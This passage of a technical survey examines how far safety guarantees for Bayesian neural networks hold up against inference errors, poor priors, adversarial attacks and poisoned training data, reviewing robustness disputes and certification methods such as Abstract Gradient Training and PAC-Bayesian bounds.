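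The reference itself may be imperfect. Izmailov and colleagues point out that one can never be sure such a chain has found all the important regions. Their chains agreed well on most predictions, but the distributions of some individual weights clearly differed between chains. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the samples and found that the accuracy of the chains differed by up to 8% on some corruptions. One chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption considered. A proof that covers the samples of one chain may therefore fail for another chain from the same posterior.

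In a newer, smaller comparison, Klein trained networks with 100 hidden units on clear and ambiguous digits. Test accuracy was 96.6% with variational inference and 95.8% with a version of HMC. But when the networks had to recognize images of clothing as unfamiliar, the AUC was 75% for variational inference and 99% for HMC, a weakness in variational inference that test accuracy would not have revealed. A convolutional network trained with variational inference raised the AUC to 93%, so the gap depends on the architecture as well as the inference method. Variational inference needed about a hundredth of the computation that HMC did.

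### The prior and the model

Exact inference would remove the difference between $q$ and $p$, but $p$ itself depends on the prior, the architecture and the likelihood.

The prior matters most for weights that the training data don't constrain. If a pixel is black in every training image, the first-layer weights attached to it never affect the likelihood. With independent priors, the posterior for these weights equals the prior, however many images there are. Suppose 100 pixels are always black in training, the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and the specification allows each pixel to brighten by 0.1. An attacker who knows the sampled network can then shift the input of a hidden unit by about 4 in either direction. $P_{\text{safe}}$ for this specification therefore depends directly on a prior that developers often choose for convenience.

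Ordinary performance tests can miss this. Izmailov and colleagues tried three types of prior for classifying film reviews, and accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%. They suggest that a wide prior favours networks that are overconfident individually but well calibrated when averaged. For some images, successive HMC samples alternated between giving the correct class a probability near 1 and near 0. Such a BNN may have a reasonable averaged prediction but a low $P_{\text{safe}}$. Feng and colleagues cite experiments by Blaas and Roberts in which narrower priors made a network more robust but prevented it from fitting the data.

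Some practitioners sharpen the posterior by raising it to a power $1/T$ with $T$ below 1. For a Gaussian posterior, $T = 0.25$ halves every standard deviation, so the weight boxes in a proof contain more probability without any new data. Izmailov and colleagues found that BNNs mostly do not need this sharpening to perform well. Earlier researchers had argued that they do, based on results that Izmailov and colleagues attribute largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

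The activation function can matter as much as the inference method. Klein used the same HMC sampler to train networks on a simple task with two crescent-shaped classes. With sigmoid activations, the network had the highest accuracy of the ten variants, 90.5%, but its AUC for detecting unfamiliar inputs was 48%, slightly worse than guessing. With sine activations, accuracy was 86.1% and the AUC was 97%. The ranking changed on another task, so no activation function was best on every task.

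If the model has the wrong form, its predictions can also be wrong with little uncertainty. Suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, but the model is a straight line, $y = wx$. With 10,000 evenly spread examples and an assumed noise level of 0.1, the posterior for $w$ centers around 0.75 with a standard deviation of only 0.0017. A verifier could correctly prove that the model's prediction at $x = 1$ stays below 0.8 with probability almost 1, but the true value there is 1. More data would make the posterior narrower without moving it closer to the truth.

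Neural networks are far more flexible than a straight line, but the same problem arises if a dynamics model omits a relevant variable, such as the load a vehicle carries.

### The dispute over natural robustness

Some researchers have argued that Bayesian averaging itself protects a network against attacks. If this were true in general, a BNN might need less verification.

In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) base a theoretical argument on the fact that real images fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. A network that fits the data perfectly has zero loss everywhere on that surface, so an attacker gains nothing from small steps along it, but the data do not determine how the network behaves away from it.

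For example, suppose $x_2 = 0$ in all the training data. The functions $f(x) = x_1 + a x_2$ then fit the data equally well for every value of $a$. An attacker can change the output of any single network by changing $x_2$, but for each network with slope $a$ there is another with slope $-a$. If the posterior gives them equal weight, the slopes cancel and the average has no gradient in $x_2$ for the attacker to follow.

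The proof assumes unlimited data, an infinitely wide network, complete training, an uninformative prior and the exact posterior. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result using Gaussian processes. The slopes away from the surface then cancel for any amount of data, but the network must still be infinitely wide and the surface must be flat. The slopes along the surface disappear only if the network also fits the data everywhere on it.

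Neither theorem certifies a region of inputs, because the output can still change away from a point where the average gradient is zero. For example, the function $1 - 4x^2$ has zero slope at $x = 0$ but falls to 0 at $x = 0.5$. The theorems also concern the averaged prediction, so the individual networks can all be vulnerable, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ may be low, even when the theorems apply.

Both groups supported the theory with experiments on finite networks. Carbone and colleagues attacked an HMC-trained BNN on MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.1. They reported that it classified 96% of images correctly under a single-step gradient attack and 97% under an attack with many small steps. In similar tests with a different network, Bortolussi and colleagues reported that the many-step attack failed on 86% of images when the network was trained with HMC, 51% when it was trained with variational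 inference, and 33% when it was an ordinary network.

In a 2020 experiment, random changes reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 85%, while the many-step attack, with changes of the same size, left it at 97%. The attack did less damage than random noise, so it had not found the worst inputs, and the network's true accuracy under attack was at most 85%. This result should have been a warning, but Carbone and colleagues took it as evidence that the gradients had vanished.

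Feng and colleagues examined the code and found three problems:

- The attack averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' losses. It should have used the gradient of the loss for the averaged prediction, which is what determines the decision.
- Very large scores before the softmax caused numerical overflow, so many of the computed gradients were zero.
- The code applied the softmax twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a certain prediction into a probability of only 0.23, which flattens the loss that the attacker is trying to increase.

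The table shows accuracy under the many-step attack before and after they corrected these errors, along with accuracy under the same attack for networks they trained themselves.

| Network | Data | Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, original report | MNIST | 0.1 | 97.0% |
| HMC, corrected attack | MNIST | 0.3 | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, original report | MNIST | 0.1 | 93.8% |
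| Variational inference, corrected attack | MNIST | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| HMC, original report | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 82.6% |
| HMC, new network | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 6.7% |
| Ordinary network, new | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 8.0% |

The MNIST rows are not directly comparable, because the corrected attack allowed changes three times as large. The Fashion-MNIST rows use the same limit but different networks, and in them the HMC network did no better than an ordinary one. Feng and colleagues also report no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks for smaller changes. They found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in the code for the robust training method that Wicker and colleagues later used for their traffic-sign network. Correcting these errors reduced one HMC result from 40% to about 6%.

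The best remaining evidence for natural robustness comes from Bortolussi and colleagues, who found that a gradient-free attack was much less effective against BNNs than against ordinary networks. However, this attack estimates slopes by comparing outputs for nearby inputs, so it can also fail when numerical saturation makes those outputs identical.

Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorems, and their experiments do not test them directly. Their appendix describes HMC runs with 20 steps of size 0.001 per sample, a total distance of 0.02. The rule that Izmailov and colleagues recommend gives a distance of 1.57 for a prior with a standard deviation of 1. Such short runs may have explored only a small part of the posterior. The HMC tests also covered only a network with about 100,000 parameters. An exact posterior might therefore still be more robust, but a developer with only an approximate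 one cannot rely on that.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a BNN's uncertainty can reveal an attack. Half of the test images were attacked, and the system rejected the images it was least certain about. They averaged its accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. Random rejection would score 50% and perfect detection 87.5%. On MNIST, an attack that also lowered the network's uncertainty reduced the score to 20% for variational inference and 60% for HMC. HMC's better inference helped, but it did not make detection dependable, because HMC scored only 41% on Fashion-MNIST, below random rejection.

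Later work has mostly stopped relying on natural robustness. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, agree that Bayesian methods do not guarantee it, though they say this is still debated. Their attacks can push the whole predictive distribution towards a target the attacker chooses, and need only samples from that distribution to estimate the gradients. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains BNNs on attacked inputs, in some versions mixed equally with clean ones.

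### Guarantees over a set of distributions

If nobody knows which posterior is right, a verifier can require the guarantee to hold for several. A set of distributions that are all considered plausible is a credal set. For a credal set $\mathcal{Q}$, the guarantee is the lowest safe probability of any member:

$$\underline{P}_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} q(H)$$

This method applies to sets of weight distributions. Credal Bayesian networks are something else: graphical models that link variables through imprecise conditional probabilities.

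The simplest credal set contains the posteriors from a few priors or likelihoods, along with all mixtures of those posteriors. The safe probability of a mixture is a weighted average of its members' safe probabilities, so the lowest value always belongs to one of the original posteriors. If three priors give certified bounds of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.91, the guarantee for the whole set is 0.91.

Most of the computation is repeated inference, since combining five priors with three likelihoods gives 15 posteriors to compute. The verifier can reuse some of its work because whether a box of weights is safe does not depend on the distribution, so it only has to recalculate the box's probability under each posterior. But boxes chosen for one posterior may have almost no probability under another, and then the verifier has to search for new ones.

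For averaged predictions, the verifier computes a range of probabilities for each class across the posteriors in the credal set. Suppose there are two possible classes, and three posteriors give the correct one average probabilities of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48. The third posterior favors the wrong class, so the system has to abstain or ask a human. A larger credal set protects against more errors but leads to more abstentions.

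Another option is to allow each weight's mean and standard deviation to vary within a range. This covers infinitely many distributions without more training, but small errors accumulate over many weights. For the earlier box of ±4.9 standard deviations, if each of the 100,000 means can be off by up to half a standard deviation, the guaranteed probability falls from 91% to 58%.

One can also guarantee the certified bound minus $r$ for every distribution within total variation distance $r$ of $q$, by the same argument as before. This takes almost no extra computation, but the developer has to justify the value of $r$, and the comparisons with HMC suggest that realistic values may be large.

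A credal set also doesn't protect against errors that all its members share. In the straight-line example, changing the prior for $w$ would make almost no difference, because 10,000 examples outweigh any moderate prior. All the resulting posteriors would predict about 0.75 at $x = 1$, so the guarantee over the whole set would be as misleading as the guarantee for a single posterior. Including a curved model in the set would expose the error, but whoever builds the set would have to think of including one.

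## Training data that are wrong or manipulated

Bayes' theorem takes the training data as given, so if the data are wrong, even exact inference with a well-chosen model can give a misleading posterior. The posterior is wide when there are too few examples to determine the weights, and it allows for random label errors if the likelihood has a term for them, but it does not allow for systematic errors, deliberate manipulation or data from the wrong population.

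### What the posterior leaves out

Suppose a sensor records a car's stopping distance 10,000 times. The readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a constant error also shortens every reading by 2 metres. A model that assumes only random errors estimates the average distance with a posterior standard deviation of 0.01 metres, but the estimate is 2 metres too short. More readings would only narrow the posterior around the same wrong value.

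Data from the wrong population have a similar effect. If all the readings come from dry roads and the inputs do not record the weather, the network cannot distinguish a wet road from a dry one. The sampled networks then predict similar distances that are too short. Their predictions are more likely to differ if the new inputs are unlike the training data, but this is not guaranteed.

A noise term in the likelihood does not protect against an attacker who chooses which labels to change. Suppose the likelihood assumes that each label is wrong independently with probability 0.05. An attacker puts a small sticker on 50 of 10,000 images of stop signs and relabels them as speed limits. Only 0.5% of the labels are wrong, well below the assumed 5%. But a network that still classifies these 50 images as stop signs gets a likelihood of $0.05^{50}$ for their labels, while one that has learned "sticker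 means speed limit" gets $0.95^{50}$. The second likelihood is about $10^{64}$ times larger, so the posterior strongly favours the attacker's rule.

As with errors in inference, a proof about this posterior still applies to the system that runs it. The verifier cannot certify images with stickers as safe if $T$ contains them, but the proof may succeed when $T$ contains only clean images, even though the sticker will still cause a wrong prediction. A developer may also want a guarantee that still holds after retraining on new data.

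An attacker does not even need to invent examples. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, steer a posterior by deleting or duplicating a few observations. The attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood, and chooses a quantity $h(w)$ whose posterior average should change. If $m_i$ is the number of copies of example $i$, then

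$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[h(w)]}{\partial m_i} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(h(w),\ \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\big),$$

which the attacker can estimate from posterior samples. In experiments with regression and hierarchical models, deleting a handful of observations was enough to reverse a decision.

The same formula could help a defender. Let $h$ be 1 for unsafe networks and 0 for safe ones, so its average is $1 - P_{\text{safe}}$. Suppose 3% of the networks are unsafe, and their average log-likelihood for some example is 0.1 higher than that of the safe ones. Another copy of the example then raises the unsafe probability by about 0.003. Ranking the examples by this covariance shows which ones $P_{\text{safe}}$ depends on most. Naveiro and colleagues suggest using their method for such audits, though they did not test it on neural networks.

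### A bound for altered examples

The covariance describes small changes. A guarantee has to cover every permitted change, and for the exact posterior there is a simple one. Let $\mathcal{D}'$ be the data set after someone has altered $k$ examples. Assume that altering one example changes its log-likelihood by at most $c$, whatever the weights. Then for every $w$

$$e^{-kc} \le \frac{p(\mathcal{D}' \mid w)}{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)} \le e^{kc}.$$

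The posterior probability of a set $A$ of weight vectors is the integral of likelihood times prior over $A$, divided by the same integral over all weights. The alteration can raise the numerator by a factor of at most $e^{kc}$ and lower the denominator by at most the same factor, so

$$p(A \mid \mathcal{D}') \le e^{2kc}\, p(A \mid \mathcal{D}).$$

If $c = 0.05$ and the set $A$ of unsafe weight vectors has probability 0.03, altering one example can raise that probability to about 0.033 at most, and altering 20 can raise it to 0.22. The argument also works in reverse, so if 0.03 comes from the altered data, the same limits apply to the probability the clean data would have given.

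The bound is slightly tighter if we compare $A$ with its complement instead of with all weights. The odds of $A$ then grow by a factor of at most $e^{2kc}$. For 20 altered examples, this lowers the bound on the probability of $A$ from 0.22 to 0.19. For 36, the first bound exceeds 1 and is useless, but the second is 0.53.

The argument comes from research on privacy. A randomized procedure is differentially private if changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output, so that the output reveals little about that person. Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling*, proved the inequality for a general distance between data sets. Using the number of altered examples as the distance gives the version above. They read the result both as a privacy guarantee for publishing a sample from the posterior and as a sign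 that the posterior is robust. Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015), in *Privacy for Free*, give a short proof for log-likelihoods that stay between $-B$ and $B$. Altering one example can then change the log-likelihood by up to $2B$, which makes the factor $e^{4B}$.

### Why the bound is hard to use for neural networks

The constant $c$ must hold for all weights, and for most models no such constant exists. Dimitrakakis and colleagues give the example of a model in which a coin never lands heads. The model assigns probability 1 to a record of all tails, but probability 0 if one entry is changed to heads. Similarly, some weight vectors in a BNN give a label a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so the log-likelihood has no lower bound.

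A developer can bound the likelihood, for example by mixing 99% of the network's class probabilities with 1% of a uniform distribution over ten classes. Every label then has a probability between 0.001 and 0.991, so $c = \ln 991 \approx 6.9$. But $e^{2c}$ is almost a million, so a single altered label could in principle turn a negligible unsafe probability into a large one.

Wang and colleagues reduce the constant by scaling down the log-likelihood. Lowering the constant from 6.9 to 0.05 requires dividing the log-likelihood by 138, which gives 60,000 images about as much weight as 435 would have without scaling. The posterior becomes far less sensitive to any one example because the training data as a whole have much less influence on it.

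Dimitrakakis and colleagues also give a bound for cases where $c$ grows with the weights but the prior makes large values unlikely. It contains the ratio of the highest likelihood any weight vector achieves to the average likelihood under the prior. For a network that can fit thousands of labels almost perfectly, this ratio is so large that the bound is vacuous.

The inequality also applies to the exact posterior, whereas a variational optimizer may converge to a quite different solution after a small change to the data. If the approximate posterior is within total variation distance $d$ of the exact one for both data sets, its unsafe probability $u$ can rise to at most $e^{2kc}(u + d) + d$. With $u = 0.03$, $d = 0.1$, $c = 0.05$ and one altered example, this bound is 0.24, compared with 0.033 when $d = 0$, so almost all of the increase comes from the approximation.

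### Enclosing every possible training run

Another approach analyzes the training algorithm instead of the posterior. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents Abstract Gradient Training, which computes a box containing every set of parameters that training could produce from any permitted version of the data. The method covers ordinary networks, which have one value for each parameter.

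Gradient training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The method starts with a box of zero width around the initial parameters and does the following for each batch:

1. Enclose the gradient of each example, for all parameters in the current box and all permitted changes to the example. This takes bound propagation forwards through the network and then backwards.
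2. For each parameter, assume that the attacker altered the $n$ examples that matter most, and compute limits on the average gradient.
3. Subtract the largest possible step from the lower limit of the parameter and the smallest possible step from the upper limit.

Each new box contains everything reachable from the previous one, so the last box contains every possible result. To certify a prediction, a verifier shows that all networks in this box choose the same class. This is the same task as checking a box of weights for a BNN, for which the researchers point to methods by Wicker and colleagues and by Adams and colleagues.

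In the bounded version of the attack, an attacker can change the features of up to $n$ examples by at most $\epsilon$ and their labels by at most $\nu$. In the unbounded version, the attacker can add or remove up to $n$ arbitrary examples. A single extreme example could then produce an enormous gradient, so the training algorithm has to clip every gradient component to $[-\kappa, \kappa]$. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) treats deletion as a separate case, which gives tighter bounds because deleting examples introduces no new gradients.

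All the certificates assume that the initial parameters, the order of the examples and settings such as the step size stay fixed. The calculation allows for an attacker who alters $n$ examples in every batch, but a guarantee for the whole data set covers only $n$ altered examples in total, because they might all fall into the same batch.

### Why the boxes become too wide

The main weakness appears even in a model with one parameter, which predicts the same number $w$ for every input. Its loss for a label $y$ is $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$, with gradient $w - y$. Each batch contains the same ten examples, all with label 1, and an attacker may shift one label by up to 1 in either direction. Training starts at $w = 0$, and each step subtracts half the average gradient from $w$.

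After one step, the method gives the exact range for $w$, $[0.45, 0.55]$. After two, it gives $[0.625, 0.875]$, but the true range is $[0.675, 0.825]$. The method combines the lowest value of $w$ from the first step with the gradient at the highest, although the value and gradient must come from the same $w$. The computed width then grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step and reaches 11.3 after ten steps, when the true width is 0.2.

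Real training has the same problem. In a test on half-moons, an artificial data set with two crescent-shaped classes, Sosnin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with ten parameters on 128 examples and let the attacker flip one label. They compared interval bounds with optimization programs that describe all 14 training steps at once:

| Method | Total width of the box | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
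| Linear program | 207.7 | 157 s |
| Mixed-integer linear program | 16.6 | 9,020 s |
| Exact program | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

For every parameter, some actual label flip reached the limits from the exact program. However, solving an exact program for each step separately still gave a width of 198.5, so most of the looseness comes from ignoring how the steps depend on each other. This is a drawback for methods such as *MIBP-Cert* (2024), which also uses optimization programs but bounds the parameters one step at a time.

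### What the certificates achieved

The interval version is fast enough for larger networks, usually taking less than twice as long as ordinary training. For a network with 50 hidden units that predicts household electricity use, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) obtained meaningful limits on the error even when an attacker could slightly change every training example. The limits were looser for wider and deeper networks. Large batches tightened them, because a fixed number of altered examples makes up a smaller share of a large batch.

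In another experiment, the researchers retrained only the final fully connected layer of a network that distinguishes normal from abnormal retinal scans, adding possibly poisoned scans of a rare condition. Each batch held 6,000 scans, half of them of the new condition. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until about 600 scans per batch had wrong labels. Changing pixel values by more than 0.02 in about 500 scans had the same effect. The guarantees were weaker against hidden triggers, where the attacker can also change the test image. Allowing changes of 0.009 to the test image reduced the guaranteed accuracy to below 50%, even without any poisoning.

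In a comparison on MNIST digits with flipped labels, Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training in every setting, but took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training images among 3,000 networks and takes a vote. Each altered image affects only one network, so it can reduce the winner's lead by at most two votes, and a lead of 101 votes survives 50 altered images.

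The voting argument does not depend on how each network learns, so it would also hold for a vote among 3,000 BNNs if each one's decision depended only on its own share of the data. But with 60,000 images, each BNN would be trained on only 20 of them.

Exact answers are possible only for very small problems. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that finding the exact robustness to label changes is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, encode poisoning, training and the final test in a single optimization problem, whose solution gives both the worst attack and the exact guarantee.

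The tests used linear models with at most 320 training examples. On the half-moons dataset with 100 examples, the solver proved its answer optimal within an hour only when fewer than six labels were flipped. For larger attacks, it still returned a valid bound. The earlier methods guaranteed only 0% accuracy in all these experiments. The guarantee holds for only one random seed, so retraining with a different seed requires a new proof.

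### Extending the method to a variational posterior

Variational inference also trains by gradient steps, but it adjusts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each weight. At every step it draws noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and evaluates the network at $w = \mu + s\varepsilon$. If the noise draws are fixed in advance, like the order of the examples, each step is an ordinary calculation that intervals can enclose. For a standard normal prior, the gradient of the divergence from the prior is $\mu$ for the mean and $s - 1/s$ for the standard deviation, so the lower limit on $s$ must stay above zero.

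The result would be a range for every mean and standard deviation, which is a credal set like those described earlier. The guarantee for the whole set would apply to the approximate posterior that the software produces, so it would not need a limit on the log-likelihood or a comparison with the exact posterior.

A useful guarantee requires tight bounds on the weight means. In the earlier example with 100,000 weights, letting each mean move by half a standard deviation reduced the guaranteed probability from 91% to 58%. The MNIST networks with broader posteriors have standard deviations of around 0.001, so limiting the shift to half a standard deviation would require keeping every mean within about 0.0005 of its normal value under all permitted attacks. Interval bounds that widen at each training step are unlikely to stay that narrow over thousands of steps.

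Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) would be even harder because it accepts or rejects each proposed move. A tiny change in the data can reverse one of these decisions and send the chain down a different path, so the enclosure has to cover both outcomes.

Nobody appears to have published a poisoning certificate for a BNN. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the robust training method used for the traffic-sign network. The method guards against altered inputs near the training points, but it assumes that the training set itself is genuine.

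### Guarantees about unseen data

Even with genuine data, a developer may want to know how well the posterior will perform on new examples. PAC-Bayesian bounds address this question (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Let $r(w)$ be a network's average loss on $n$ training examples, $R(w)$ its expected loss on new examples from the same source, and $\pi$ the prior. In one common form, with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the random choice of training data,

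$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[R(w)] \le \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[r(w)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) + \ln(1/\beta)}{n} + \psi.$$

The fraction grows as $q$ moves further from the prior to fit the data, and $\psi$ depends on how much the loss varies. The bound holds for every $q$ at once, so it applies to an approximate posterior as well as the exact one.

In *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) derived such bounds for inputs under attack. Their model predicts $\theta^\top x$, and an attacker may move the input $x$ by a distance of up to $\delta$. The worst move is along $\theta$ and changes the prediction by $\delta\|\theta\|$. With $\theta = (3, 4)$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the change is 0.5, so an error of 1 grows to 1.5. They use this worst-case error in the likelihood and call the resulting posterior a robust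 posterior.

With $\delta = 0.1$, the robust posterior had a lower average loss under attack than the ordinary one on each of seven real data sets. The differences were small. The largest was a drop from 1.254 to 1.218, and some were within the variation between runs.

The certificates are loose. The term corresponding to $\psi$ does not shrink as the data set grows, and computing it requires the length of the true parameter vector, which is unknown in practice. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested the bounds on artificial data with five features, a noise variance of 1/9 and a prior variance of 0.01. If the inputs have an average squared length of 1 and $\delta = 0.1$, this term alone is about 7.6, while the true parameters would have an average loss of about 0.5 under attack. They acknowledge that their bounds may look conservative, and describe them as the first rigorous bounds of their kind.

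The divergence term is also an obstacle for BNNs. The 2×50 MNIST network has about 42,000 weights with standard deviations of around 0.001, compared with 1 under the prior, so each weight adds at least 6.4 to the divergence. Dividing the total by the 60,000 training images gives about 4.5, which is higher than the log loss of 2.3 for a classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability.

Even a tight PAC-Bayesian bound limits only the average error over future inputs and over the posterior. A system with an error rate bounded at 2% may still fail on every red traffic light at night if such images make up less than 2% of the total. By contrast, a robustness proof at one input rules out failure throughout a chosen set $T$, however rare its members are, but does not cover inputs outside $T$.

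A robustness proof about the deployed posterior holds wherever the training data came from, but the PAC-Bayesian bound no longer applies once someone has tampered with the training set. The bound requires independent examples from the same source as the future inputs.
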